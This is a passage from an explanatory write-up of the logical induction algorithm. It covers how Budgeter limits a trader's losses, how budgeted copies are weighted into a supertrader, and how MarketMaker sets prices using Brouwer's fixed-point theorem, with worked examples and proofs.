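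The original shortcut can also work if the list is in order of program length. A short program can wait until day $2^i$, for some large $i$, and then copy the original's trades on a tiny scale. Writing down $i$ takes so few bits that this program appears on the list long before day $2^i$, so the start-day rule removes none of its trades. If the scale is small enough to make up for the trades it skips, the copy never loses as much as 1 dollar. But this proof depends on the order of the list, while using one copy per budget works with any order.

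## Limiting one trader's losses with a budget

Budgeter takes a trader T and a budget of $b$ dollars and produces a copy of T that never loses more than $b$ dollars in any plausible world. The copy makes the same trades as T until one of them could use up the budget. It makes as much of that trade as the budget allows, then never trades again.

### The procedure

On day $n$, Budgeter has T's strategies for days 1 to $n$ and the market's prices for days 1 to $n-1$. The prices for day $n$ do not exist yet, so T's newest strategy is still a formula. In Garrabrant and colleagues' version, Budgeter then does the following.

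1. Look through T's record. If T was worth $-b$ dollars or less on any earlier day, in any world that was plausible on that day, the copy trades nothing today.
2. Otherwise, go through the worlds that are plausible today. In each one, compare the money T has available with what today's trade would lose, and work out how much of the trade T could afford, up to all of it.
3. Multiply the whole trade by the smallest of these fractions.

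If the first step does not stop the copy, its trade is

$$B_n = T_n \cdot \min_{W}\; \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\; \dfrac{-W(T_n)}{\,b + W\big(\sum_{i \le n-1} T_i\big)}\right)},$$

where the minimum runs over all worlds $W$ that are plausible on day $n$. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $W\big(\sum_{i \le n-1} T_i\big)$ is what T's earlier trades are worth in the world $W$. Adding $b$ gives the money T has available there.
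- $-W(T_n)$ is what today's trade would lose in $W$. It is negative if the trade would gain.
- The inner fraction is the loss divided by the money available. A value of 2.5 means that the trade could lose two and a half times what T has.
- Taking the larger of this value and 1 leaves the trade alone wherever T can afford it or gains from it.
- Dividing 1 by the result gives the fraction of the trade that T can afford in $W$, so 2.5 becomes 0.4.
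- The minimum picks the world that allows the least.

The money available is always positive here, because T was worth more than $-b$ dollars yesterday in every world that was plausible then, and every world that is plausible today was also plausible yesterday. The first step must also stop a trader worth exactly $-b$ dollars, because it has no money available and the formula would divide by zero. Fletcher's summary stops only traders that have fallen below $-b$.

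### An example with a budget of two dollars

On day 1, T buys two shares of a sentence φ at 60 cents each. This costs $1.20, which is within the budget, so the copy makes the same trade. On day 2, T orders four shares of another sentence, ψ, at 50 cents each. The deductive process has not output anything about either sentence, so all four combinations of truth values are plausible. The amounts below are in dollars.

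| World | Money available on day 2 | Gain from the full trade | Fraction T can afford | T's value after day 2 | Copy's value after day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ true, ψ true | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| φ true, ψ false | 2.80 | −2.00 | 1 | −1.20 | 0.00 |
| φ false, ψ true | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| φ false, ψ false | 0.80 | −2.00 | 0.4 | −3.20 | −2.00 |

In the bottom row, T has 80 cents left and could lose 2 dollars. The copy therefore makes 0.4 of the trade, buying 1.6 shares of ψ for 80 cents. If both sentences are false, the copy loses exactly its budget.

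From day 3 on, the copy does nothing, because T was worth −3.20 dollars on day 2 in a world that was plausible that day. IssaRice wondered whether the first step of the procedure ever takes effect, and here it does. The copy cannot trade even if the deductive process outputs both φ and ψ on day 3, which would put the copy 1.60 dollars ahead in every plausible world.

The result can depend on when the process outputs a sentence. If it had output "φ or ψ" on day 2, the bottom row would not have been plausible when Budgeter checked the trade. The copy would have bought all four shares, its worst plausible value would have been −1.20 dollars, and it could have continued trading.

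### Why a computer can carry out the check

There are infinitely many plausible worlds, but T has traded only finitely many sentences, and its holdings have the same value in any two worlds that agree on those sentences. The example therefore has only four cases to check.

Budgeter must also determine which cases are plausible. It lists the atoms (sentences that propositional logic doesn't break down further) that occur in $D_n$ or in the sentences T has traded, then tries every combination of truth values for them. A case is plausible if at least one combination produces it and makes everything in $D_n$ true. The search always ends, but it can take very long because $k$ atoms have $2^k$ combinations.

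### Why Budgeter shrinks trades instead of cancelling them

The copy's trading strategy, like any other, must change continuously with today's prices. Budgeter's first step preserves this continuity because it uses only past prices, so its result is fixed before today's prices exist. For the same reason, the money available in the formula is a known positive number. Today's prices enter only through $T_n$, and the formula applies only permitted operations to them. Dividing 1 by the larger of 1 and some value is the permitted form of division, and the smaller of $x$ and $y$ can be written as $-\max(-x, -y)$.

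In the example, let $q$ be the price of ψ on day 2. If both sentences are false, the full trade loses $4q$ dollars and T has 80 cents, so the copy buys

$$\frac{4}{\max(1,\; 5q)}$$

shares. It buys all four at any price up to 20 cents. Above that it spends exactly 80 cents, so the number of shares falls smoothly as the price rises.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* describes a version that cancels altogether any trade that the trader cannot afford, and states that this makes no difference to the algorithm. But whether a trader can afford a trade depends on today's price, so a small change in that price can take the order from full size to zero. Suppose two traders have 1 dollar each, and one always orders two shares of φ while the other always sells one.

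If the price is 50 cents or less, the buyer can afford the purchase, so together the two traders buy one share and gain at least 50 cents if φ is true. If the price is above 50 cents, the rule cancels the purchase, so together they sell one share and gain more than 50 cents if φ is false. From day 2 on, the market must set a price that keeps the combined gain to 25 cents or less, but no such price exists.

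Scaling solves this by shrinking the buyer's order to $1/p$ shares when the price $p$ is above 50 cents. At a price of 1 dollar, the buyer orders one share, the other trader sells one, and the two orders cancel.

Cancelling trades can work if each trade has a limit on its losses. In *bounded oracle induction*, no trade can lose more than 1 dollar. The budget check uses only past days and blocks a trader whose value has fallen below $-b+1$ dollars in a world that was plausible at the time. According to *Oracle Induction Proofs*, the worst case is a trader that barely passes the check and then loses 1 dollar on its next trade, which leaves it at $-b$ dollars, apart from errors in estimating its value. The traders in the original construction have no such limit, so a check of past days alone would come too late.

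### Three properties and their proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the only three facts about Budgeter that the supertrader's construction uses. Let $V_n(W)$ be the value of T's trades up to day $n$ in the world $W$, with $V_0(W) = 0$.

The first is that Budgeter does not change a trader that stays above $-b$. More exactly, if $V_m(W) > -b$ for every day $m \le n$ and every world $W$ plausible on day $m$, then $B_n = T_n$. Since T has never been at $-b$ or lower, the first step does not stop the copy. On day $n$ we have

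$$V_{n-1}(W) + W(T_n) = V_n(W) > -b, \quad\text{so}\quad -W(T_n) < b + V_{n-1}(W).$$

In every plausible world, therefore, today's loss is smaller than the money available, so every fraction in the third step is 1 and the trade goes through unchanged.

The second is that the copy is never worth less than $-b$ dollars in a plausible world, whatever T does. The original proof is by contradiction, but we can also prove this by following the copy through time. Let $d$ be the first day on which T is worth $-b$ dollars or less in some plausible world. If there is no such day, the copy always matches T and stays above $-b$.

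Before day $d$, the copy also matches T, so it is above $-b$ in every plausible world. On day $d$ it makes a fraction $s$ of T's trade. In any plausible world $W$ where the trade does not lose money, the copy's value does not fall. Where it does lose money, $s$ is at most the fraction that T can afford in $W$:

$$s \le \frac{b + V_{d-1}(W)}{-W(T_d)}, \quad\text{so}\quad V_{d-1}(W) + s\,W(T_d) \ge -b.$$

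The copy never trades after day $d$, so its value in each world stays the same. Worlds can drop out of the plausible set but never join it, so the copy's lowest plausible value cannot fall further.

This proof also shows that Budgeter reduces at most one of a trader's trades, because it changes nothing before day $d$ and no trades remain for it to reduce after day $d$.

The third fact is that if T exploits the market, so does its copy for some whole-number budget. T's plausible values have a lower limit, so they all stay above $-b$ for some whole number $b$. By the first fact, the copy with budget $b$, or any larger budget, makes exactly T's trades every day. Its plausible values are therefore the same as T's, with a lower limit and no upper one.

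*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* uses budgets to argue in the opposite direction, from prices to a market. Take any prices that T does not exploit, and let a second trader, M, always do the reverse of what T's budgeted copy does. The copy's gains are bounded, so M's losses are too. If M's budget is larger than that bound, Budgeter never alters M's trades. The two traders' orders then cancel every day, and the given prices balance the market. If T did exploit the prices, M would eventually exhaust any budget and stop trading, and nothing would cancel T's orders. The same argument works for all efficient traders together if their budgets have a finite total.

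### Why the worst world sets the limit

IssaRice explains the minimum in the formula with a trader who has 10 dollars. Alice predicts that its next trade will lose 30 dollars, Bob predicts 50, and one of them is right. If the trader makes 10/50 of the trade, it loses 6 dollars when Alice is right and 10 when Bob is. If we used the average prediction of 40 dollars instead, the trader would make 10/40 of the trade and lose 12.50 dollars when Bob is right, which is more than it has.

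An average would also need a probability for each world. Taking these probabilities from the market's own prices would not limit a trader's losses, because every trade is worth zero at the prices at which it is made. If the price always stays at 50 cents, the holdings of Trader B from the earlier example are worth exactly zero every day, so Trader B would pass every check while its losses grew without limit.

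Markets for ordinary events can use the same worst-case standard. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) adopts a "natural budget constraint" from earlier work by Fortnow and Sami, which requires a trader's loss to stay within its budget for every possible outcome. In the 2025 paper's simulations, prices moved to the traders' beliefs with any budget, but moved faster with larger ones.

### When a trader can spend its gains

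A trader's winnings add to what it can stake, but a gain can offset losses only in worlds where the trader has that gain. After day 1 of the two-dollar example, T is 80 cents ahead if φ is true and 1.20 dollars behind if φ is false. The gain does not help T buy ψ, because φ and ψ might both be false.

The gain can, however, support a bet that loses only when φ is true. Suppose that on day 2 T sells shares of φ at 60 cents instead of buying ψ. Each share it sells loses 40 cents if φ is true, and in those worlds T has 2.80 dollars available. It can therefore sell seven shares, risking 2.80 dollars, which is more than its original budget. If φ is true, T ends at exactly −2 dollars.

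A trader can use a gain for any bet once every plausible world includes that gain. Suppose the two-sentence trader from the earlier example has a budget of 3 dollars. On day 1 it spent 2.50 dollars on five shares of each sentence. When the process outputs "φ or ψ" on day 2, those shares become worth at least 5 dollars, so the trader has at least 5.50 dollars available.

A simpler rule would check each asset separately, as in the market that *market logic i* sketches. A trader's cash in that market may not fall below zero, and anyone who sells a share they do not own must keep a full dollar to cover it. Under this rule, the two-sentence trader would have only 50 cents to spend on day 2, so the market would reject its next order of 2.10 dollars.

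According to the same post, an earlier draft of *Logical Induction* handled such cases with special exchange rules. For example, a trader could exchange one share of a sentence and one share of its negation for a dollar, and similar rules are possible for the other logical connectives. Checking the whole portfolio in every plausible world makes these rules unnecessary, because every plausible world already respects the connectives.

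### Whether to let a silenced trader return

The ban on further trading can look harsh. In the two-dollar example, one bad world on day 2 permanently stops the copy from trading, even if the process rules that world out the next day. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* uses a more lenient rule, which cancels a trade that the trader cannot afford and checks the trader's next order afresh.

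Budgeter could let the copy return to trading without cancelling trades. It would track the copy's own holdings instead of T's. On days when the copy had nothing left in some plausible world, the copy would not trade. On other days, Budgeter would scale T's trade to the copy's money. All three properties would still hold. The strategy would also still be continuous, because whether the copy traded on a given day would not depend on that day's prices. If the process output φ and ψ on day 3, the copy would have 3.60 dollars and could trade again.

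However, T bases its later trades on its own holdings, which can differ from the copy's. After day 2, T has four shares of ψ and the copy has 1.6. If T then sells its four shares to take a profit, it has no stake left in ψ. A copy that also sold four shares would owe 2.4 shares and would be betting against ψ. Scaling down the sale would limit the copy's losses, but the copy still would not be following T's plan.

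Permanent silencing avoids this mismatch because the copy never acts on T's orders once its holdings differ from T's. It also doesn't weaken the proof. In the example, T's worst value is −3.20 dollars after two days, so the copy with a budget of 4 dollars still makes all of T's trades.

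## Weighting the budgeted traders and adding them up

The supertrader is a weighted sum over two lists, one of traders and one of budgets. For entry $k$ on the list of traders, let $S^k$ be the version that starts trading on day $k$. Let $B^{k,b}$ be the copy of $S^k$ that Budgeter keeps from losing more than $b$ dollars. On day $n$, the supertrader makes the trade

$$F_n = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b}\, B^{k,b}_n .$$

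Garrabrant and colleagues define TradingFirm as a weighted sum of budgeted copies of all the traders. The first trader's copy with a budget of 1 dollar has a weight of 1/4. The weight halves with each step down the list of traders and with each extra dollar of budget. The copies of trader $k$ have a total weight of $2^{-k}$, so the weights of all the traders' copies add up to 1.

We have to apply Budgeter to the late-starting version of each trader, not to the original. Take the earlier example of a trader that gains $2^n$ dollars on each odd day $n$ and risks the same amount the next day. The original never has a net loss, so Budgeter would allow all its trades even with a budget of 1 dollar. If this trader is entry 4 and we delete its first three days of trades after applying Budgeter, it starts by risking 8 dollars it never won. Summed over all budgets, this could cost the supertrader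 $8 \cdot 2^{-4}$ dollars, or 50 cents. Every other copy that starts on an even day could cost another 50 cents, and the list may contain infinitely many such copies.

### From an infinite sum to a finite one

A computer has to write out $F_n$ before it can set the day's prices, so the sum must have finitely many terms. The start-day rule removes every trader after number $n$, but each of the first $n$ traders still has infinitely many budgets.

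Most of these budgets make no difference. A trader can lose at most one dollar on each share it buys or sells. Let $C$ be a whole number larger than the number of shares that any of the first $n$ traders could have traded by the end of day $n$. None of them can have lost $C$ dollars by then, so every copy with a budget above $C$ makes the same trade as $S^k$. We can replace all these copies with a single term that has their combined weight,

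$$2^{-k-(C+1)} + 2^{-k-(C+2)} + 2^{-k-(C+3)} + \cdots = 2^{-k-C}.$$

The supertrader's trade is therefore

$$F_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{b=1}^{C} 2^{-k-b}\,B^{k,b}_n \;+\; 2^{-k-C}\,S^k_n\right),$$

which has $n(C+1)$ terms. Each term is a valid trading strategy, so the sum is one too.

The number $C$ must be large enough for any prices the market might set that day. A program can find it by bounding each part of each strategy's formula, working from the inside out. Prices lie between 0 and 1, and the constants are known. The size of a sum is at most the sum of its parts' sizes, and the size of a product is at most the product of its factors' sizes. Dividing 1 by the larger of 1 and some value gives at most 1. For example, the two-sentence trader orders $10\max(0,\,1-P_n(\varphi)-P_n(\psi))$ shares of each sentence. This method gives a bound of $1+1+1=3$ for the bracket and therefore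 30 shares for the order, although the order can never exceed 10.

A bound that is too high does no harm, because the program then merely writes out some identical copies separately.

### Day 3 with three traders

Suppose that φ is an unsettled sentence that costs 50 cents on days 1 and 2, and that the first three traders on the list do the following.

- Trader 1 buys one share of φ every day.
- Trader 2 sells one share on day 2 and two shares on day 3.
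- Trader 3 buys three shares on day 3.

None of them trades more than three shares by the end of day 3, so $C = 4$ is large enough and the sum has 15 terms. The table shows each term's weight multiplied by the number of shares its trader buys if the price on day 3 is again 50 cents. Negative numbers are sales.

| Trader | Budget $1 | Budget $2 | Budget $3 | Budget $4 | All larger budgets | Total shares |
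|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 × 0 | 1/8 × 1 | 1/16 × 1 | 1/32 × 1 | 1/32 × 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 × (−1) | 1/16 × (−2) | 1/32 × (−2) | 1/64 × (−2) | 1/64 × (−2) | −3/8 |
| 3 | 1/16 × 2 | 1/32 × 3 | 1/64 × 3 | 1/128 × 3 | 1/128 × 3 | 5/16 |

At this price, only the $1 budget changes any trades. Trader 1 had spent a full dollar by the end of day 2, so Budgeter has stopped its $1 copy from trading. Trader 2 might be down $0.50 after day 2 and could lose another dollar by selling two more shares, so its $1 copy sells only one. Trader 3 could lose $1.50 on its three shares, so its $1 copy buys only two.

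The supertrader adds up the last column and buys 3/16 of a share. This total depends on the day's price, because Budgeter scales the trades differently at different prices. At a price of 1 dollar, the same three traders would together sell 1/32 of a share.

The weights in the table add up to 7/8. The remaining 1/8 belongs to traders that have not started yet.

### Why unlimited gains survive the sum

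If an efficient trader exploits a market, so does its late-starting version, and so does a copy of that version with a large enough budget. We still have to show that adding all the other copies cannot cancel that copy's gains.

Let $V^{k,b}_n(W)$ be the value of the copy $B^{k,b}$ after day $n$ in a plausible world $W$. Budgeter guarantees that this is never less than $-b$ dollars. The weighted losses of all the copies together are therefore at most

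$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b}\,b \;=\; \left(\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}\right)\left(\sum_{b=1}^{\infty} b\,2^{-b}\right) \;=\; 1 \cdot 2 \;=\; 2$$

dollars. To see that the second factor is 2, write $b\,2^{-b}$ as $b$ separate copies of $2^{-b}$ and collect them in rows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots &= 1\\
\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots &= \tfrac12\\
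\tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots &= \tfrac14
\end{aligned}$$

and so on. The rows add up to $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \cdots = 2$.

Now pick any one copy, with trader $k$ and budget $b$. The others can lose at most 2 dollars between them, so in every plausible world

$$W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} F_i\Big) \;\ge\; 2^{-k-b}\;V^{k,b}_n(W) \;-\; 2 .$$

If the chosen copy exploits the market, its plausible values have no upper limit. They still have none after being multiplied by a fixed positive number and reduced by 2, so the supertrader's gains are unlimited too. The supertrader never loses more than 2 dollars, because that bound applies to the combined losses of all the copies. It therefore exploits the market.

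A mixture is said to dominate its members when it does at least a fixed fraction as well as each of them, up to a constant. This guarantee holds for any prices, not only those chosen with the supertrader in mind. Fletcher states the result as a contrapositive: if the supertrader never exploits the market, none of the underlying traders does. If the market limits the supertrader's profit, the inequality also limits each trader's profit.

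### A check with two traders

In the earlier example, Trader A gains 1 dollar a day and Trader B loses $2^n$ dollars on day $n$. Without budgets, B's losses outweighed A's gains in the sum. We list A as entry 1 and B as entry 2, so B does not trade on the first day.

A is never behind, so Budgeter leaves all its copies alone. Together they have a weight of 1/2 and gain 50 cents a day. The copies of B have a combined weight of 1/4, and each one trades until it has lost its budget. If B has lost $L$ dollars in total, its copies have cost the supertrader

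$$\tfrac14\sum_{b=1}^{\infty}2^{-b}\min(b,L) \;=\; \tfrac12 - 2^{-L-1}$$

dollars, which is always less than 50 cents.

| Day | A's copies (dollars) | B's copies (dollars) | Sum with budgets (dollars) | Sum without budgets (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −12.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | −0.50 | 4.50 | −506.00 |
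| 20 | 10.00 | −0.50 | 9.50 | −524,277.00 |

The remaining traders have a combined weight of 1/4 and can together lose at most another 50 cents, so the complete supertrader is worth at least 9 dollars on day 20.

The general inequality gives a much smaller bound. It counts the profit of only one copy of A, and the heaviest copy has weight 1/4, so the bound is $20/4 - 2 = 3$ dollars. It also allows for losses that A's other copies never make. The difference doesn't matter for the criterion, since both bounds grow without limit.

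### Which weights would work

The proof does not require the weights to be powers of two. Suppose the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $w_{k,b}$. The weights need four properties.

1. Every weight is positive. A weight of zero would remove a copy that might be the only one to exploit the market, for example if all the larger budgets also had weight zero.
2. A program can calculate every weight as a rational number, because trading strategies are built from rational numbers.
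3. The sum of $b\,w_{k,b}$ over all traders and budgets is finite. This sum is the most the supertrader can lose.
4. For each trader, a program can add up the weights of all budgets above any given $C$. Otherwise it could not write the infinitely many identical copies as one term.

A finite sum of weights isn't enough. Suppose we give the copy of each trader with budget $b$ the trader's own weight times $1/(b(b+1))$. These factors add up to 1, but multiplying them by the budgets gives $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \cdots$, which has no finite sum. Trader B uses up larger and larger budgets, and its copies together lose about another 69 cents each day, before we apply B's own weight. If B has a weight of 1/2 and A a weight of 1/4, the supertrader loses about 10 cents a day forever on the two combined, even though A exploits the market.

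Adding another factor of $b+2$ to the denominator solves this. The table compares the original weights with these new weights and with a second alternative that uses only the budgets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

| Budgets | Weight of trader $k$ with budget $b$ | Largest possible loss of the sum | Combined weight of budgets above $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, … | $2^{-k-b}$ | $2.00 | $2^{-k-C}$ |
| 1, 2, 3, … | $\dfrac{1}{k(k+1)}\cdot\dfrac{1}{b(b+1)(b+2)}$ | $0.50 | $\dfrac{1}{k(k+1)}\cdot\dfrac{1}{2(C+1)(C+2)}$ |
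| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | $2^{-k}\,b^{-2}$ | $2.00 | $\dfrac{2^{-k}}{3\,C^2}$ if $C$ is one of the budgets |

In the second row, the traders' factors $1/(k(k+1))$ add up to 1, and the budgets contribute $1/(2\cdot 3) + 1/(3\cdot 4) + \cdots = 1/2$. In the third row, multiplying $b^{-2}$ by the budget and summing gives $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \cdots = 2$.

Doubling the budgets also shortens the sum. If Trader B started on day 1, it would have sold 4,092 shares by day 10. With whole-number budgets, the program would write out about 4,000 copies of Trader B separately. With doubling budgets, it would write out 12 copies, with budgets from 1 to 2,048 dollars, and one term for all the rest. Both alternatives give much more weight to copies with large budgets, which affects how soon the market learns from the traders that need large budgets.

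Kosoy combines the copies in two stages. The first stage merges all the budgeted copies of one trader, weighting the copy with budget $b$ by $b^{-3}$, and the result can lose at most $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots = \pi^2/6$ dollars, or about 1.64. The second stage merges the traders, weighting trader $k$ by $(k+1)^{-2}$ with $k$ starting at zero, and raises the limit to $\pi^4/36$ dollars, or about 2.71.

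Kosoy proves only that suitable forecasts exist, so no program has to add up the weights of the large budgets. A logical inductor's program would have to, which is a small obstacle because the sum of $b^{-3}$ over all budgets above $C$ is irrational. The program could use a rational approximation that gets more accurate each day. If the error could change the value of day $n$'s trade by at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, the errors would total at most 1 dollar, and the proof would still work.

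### A fund with fixed starting stakes

We can think of the supertrader as an investment fund that starts with 2 dollars and divides the money among separate accounts. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets $b\,2^{-k-b}$ dollars, the most it could lose. Across all budgets, the first trader's copies get 1 dollar in total, the second's get 50 cents and the third's get 25 cents. A copy that loses all its money closes its account and cannot draw on any other.

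The algorithm in *bounded oracle induction* chooses its budget at random. It starts with a budget of 1 dollar and flips a fair coin, adding 1 for each success and stopping at the first failure, which gives the same average budget of 2 dollars. It also limits the number of flips, so the remaining probability falls on the largest budget, much as the weights of all the large budgets end up in one term of $F_n$.

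The fund never moves money from losers to winners. By day 20 in the example with A and B, A's accounts have grown from 1 dollar to 11 and B's are almost empty. A's weight is still 1/2, so the supertrader makes half of each of A's trades, as it did on day 1.

The supertrader may therefore do much worse than its best member. A has gained 20 dollars by day 20, about twice as much as the supertrader in the table. If A were entry 10 instead of entry 1, its copies would have a combined weight of 1/1,024 and earn about a tenth of a cent a day. A manager who cared about returns would move money to A as soon as its record became clear, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't need to, because the criterion depends only on whether gains are unlimited, and any positive fraction of an unlimited gain is unlimited.

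### When the sum gains more than any member

The weighted sum dominates its members, meaning it exploits any market that one of them exploits. It can also exploit a market that none of them exploits.

Garrabrant and colleagues use this in another proof. They consider an infinite sequence of traders, whose strategies can all be written out by one efficient program. Trader $k$ risks at most 1 dollar and can gain at least $k$ dollars. Each trader's gains may be limited, so perhaps none exploits the market. The proof adds up traders 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on, giving the $j$th of these, trader $j\,2^j$, a weight of $2^{-j}$. The combined losses are at most $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$ dollar. Trader $j\,2^j$ alone can contribute at least $j$ dollars, so the sum can gain at least $j-1$ dollars for every $j$, and its gains are therefore unlimited.

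By day $n$, only the traders numbered up to $n$ take part, so this sum is itself an efficient trader. Such a series cannot exist for any logical inductor.

*Logical Induction* applies this to lists of sentences that could all be true together, such as a set of extra axioms that a program can list. Suppose the market's long-run prices for these sentences came arbitrarily close to zero. Trader $k$ could then buy $k+1$ shares at less than $1/(k+1)$ dollars each. It would spend at most 1 dollar, and it would be at least $k$ dollars ahead in a world where all the sentences are true. A logical inductor rules this out, so its long-run prices for all the sentences on such a list stay above some fixed positive number.

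## Setting prices against the combined trader

The supertrader's strategy for day $n$ is a formula that gives the number of shares it buys or sells at any given prices. MarketMaker uses this formula to look for prices at which the trade can gain almost nothing. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that raises the price of any sentence the supertrader would buy and lowers the price of any it would sell. The right prices are those that the rule leaves unchanged.

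### A single sentence

Suppose the supertrader trades only one sentence, φ, and buys $3(0.7-p)$ shares at a price of $p$ dollars. At 60 cents it buys 0.3 of a share, and at 80 cents it sells 0.3. At 70 cents it does not trade, so it gains nothing whether φ is true or false.

The rule adds the number of shares bought to the price and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$p \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p + 3(0.7-p))\big).$$

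The proof uses only the direction of the price change, so it doesn't matter that adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense. In this example, 70 cents is the only price that stays the same.

Applying the rule repeatedly may never reach that price. Starting from 60 cents, it gives 90 cents, 30 cents, 1 dollar and 10 cents, and then alternates between 1 dollar and 10 cents forever. The rule defines the right price, but the market has to find it some other way. When there is only one sentence to price, the market can repeatedly halve the range of possible prices. At 50 cents the supertrader buys, so the price should be higher, and at 75 cents it sells, so the price should be lower. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a tenth of a cent.

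Some strategies trade at every price. If a trader always buys two shares, the rule sets the price at 1 dollar, where buying cannot make a profit. If a trader always sells, the rule sets the price at zero, where selling cannot make a profit either.

### Many sentences at once

A trader's demand for one sentence can depend on the prices of others, so the market cannot always set prices one at a time. For example, suppose a trader buys $q-\tfrac12$ shares of φ and $\tfrac12-p$ shares of ψ when φ costs $p$ and ψ costs $q$.

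If ψ starts at 60 cents, the trader buys φ at any price, so φ has to cost 1 dollar. The trader then sells ψ at any price, so ψ has to cost nothing. That makes the trader sell φ until its price drops to zero, and then buy ψ until its price rises to 1 dollar, and the cycle starts again. But trading stops if both sentences cost 50 cents.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices always exist. A day's strategy trades only finitely many sentences, and MarketMaker prices all others at zero. A list of prices for the $k$ traded sentences is a point in a $k$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The adjustment rule maps this cube to itself, and it is continuous because trading strategies are continuous. By Brouwer's theorem, the rule therefore leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

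Let $V(\varphi)$ be the price of φ at an unchanged point, and let $T[\varphi]$ be the number of shares the supertrader buys there. If $T[\varphi]$ is positive, the rule would raise the price unless it were already 1 dollar, so $V(\varphi)=1$. If $T[\varphi]$ is negative, then $V(\varphi)=0$ for the same reason. In any world $W$, the trade gains

$$\sum_{\varphi} T[\varphi]\,\big(W(\varphi)-V(\varphi)\big) \;\le\; 0,$$

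because no share is worth more than 1 dollar or less than nothing.

### Prices that a computer can find

The exact prices may be irrational. If the demand for φ at price $p$ is $\tfrac12-p^2$, for example, trading stops at $1/\sqrt2$ dollars, or about 70.7 cents. A logical inductor must output rational prices, so MarketMaker uses an approximation. It searches through all lists of rational prices for the traded sentences and takes the first at which the supertrader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world.

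MarketMaker can check each list of prices because the traded sentences have only finitely many combinations of truth values. The search always ends because the largest gain in any world changes continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the exact solution. The gain therefore stays below $2^{-n}$ at all rational prices close enough to that solution, although finding such prices can take extremely long.

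The table shows which prices would pass if the demand were $3(0.7-p)$ every day.

| Day | Largest gain allowed | Acceptable prices (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 41.5 to 88.8 cents |
| 5 | 3.1 cents | 66.9 to 71.5 cents |
| 10 | 0.1 cents | 69.89 to 70.05 cents |

The condition limits the trader's gain from the whole trade, whereas Fletcher describes the approximation as meaning that any share the trader buys is worth more than $1-2^{-n}$ dollars and any share it sells is worth less than $2^{-n}$ dollars. Under the actual condition, the trader in the table can still buy a tiny fraction of a share on day 10 at 69.9 cents per share. If it instead bought a thousand shares whatever the price, a price just above $1-2^{-10}$ dollars would be too low, because it could gain almost a dollar.

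MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process, and it checks every combination of truth values, including those that proofs have already ruled out. Proofs affect prices only through Budgeter. Once the process outputs φ, a trader that keeps selling φ below 1 dollar loses money in every plausible world and uses up its budget unless it makes money on other trades. A trader that buys φ can no longer lose money on the purchase. Suppose that, once the sellers have run out of budget, the supertrader buys a quarter of a share at any price. On day 10, MarketMaker limits its gain to 1/1,024 of a dollar, so φ must cost at least 99.6 cents.

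### Why no efficient trader exploits the market

By the end of day $n$, the supertrader's total gain in any world is at most

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots+2^{-n} \;=\; 1-2^{-n} \;<\; 1$$

dollar. This completes the proof. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Because the supertrader dominates every efficient trader, it would exploit the market too, and its gains would be unlimited. But they never reach 1 dollar. No efficient trader therefore exploits the market, and since a computer can carry out every step, the market is a logical inductor.

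### A cap on each trader's profit

The limit on the supertrader's gains also limits how much any one trader can win. Let $V$ now stand for the value, in some plausible world, of the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$. The supertrader is worth less than 1 dollar in that world. It is also worth at least $2^{-k-b}\,V-2$ dollars, since the other copies can lose at most 2 dollars between them, so

$$2^{-k-b}\,V - 2 < 1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V < 3\cdot 2^{\,k+b}.$$

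| Position on the list | Weight of the copy with a budget of $1 | Cap on its value (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2,048 | 6,144 |
| 20 | 1/2,097,152 | 6,291,456 |
| 100 | about $3.9\times10^{-31}$ | about $7.6\times10^{30}$ |

These caps follow from the constants in the proof, not from profits observed in a running market, and actual profits could be far smaller. To come close to 6,144 dollars, the copy at position 10 would need every other copy to lose almost its whole budget in the same world. Its weighted profit would then be 3 dollars, 2 from the other copies' losses and 1 from the market.

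We can tighten the cap for a trader that is never down by 1 dollar or more, because all its copies make the same trades. At position 10, the copies have a combined weight of 1/1,024, so the trader's value must stay below 3,072 dollars.

Exact prices would also lower the cap. The combined gambler makes no profit at the forecasts in Kosoy's proof. With such prices, the 3 in the formula would become 2, and the first cap in the table would fall to 4,096 dollars.

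Moving a trader one place down the list doubles its cap, and so does adding 1 dollar to its budget. The number of days of mispricing the cap permits depends on how much the trader can earn each day.

### Defensive forecasting

Setting prices against a known betting strategy is older than logical induction. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studies a game with three players, Skeptic, Forecaster and Reality. In each round, Skeptic announces how many tickets to buy as a continuous function of the price. Forecaster then sets the price, and Reality decides whether a ticket pays 1 dollar or nothing. The price is Forecaster's probability that the ticket will pay.

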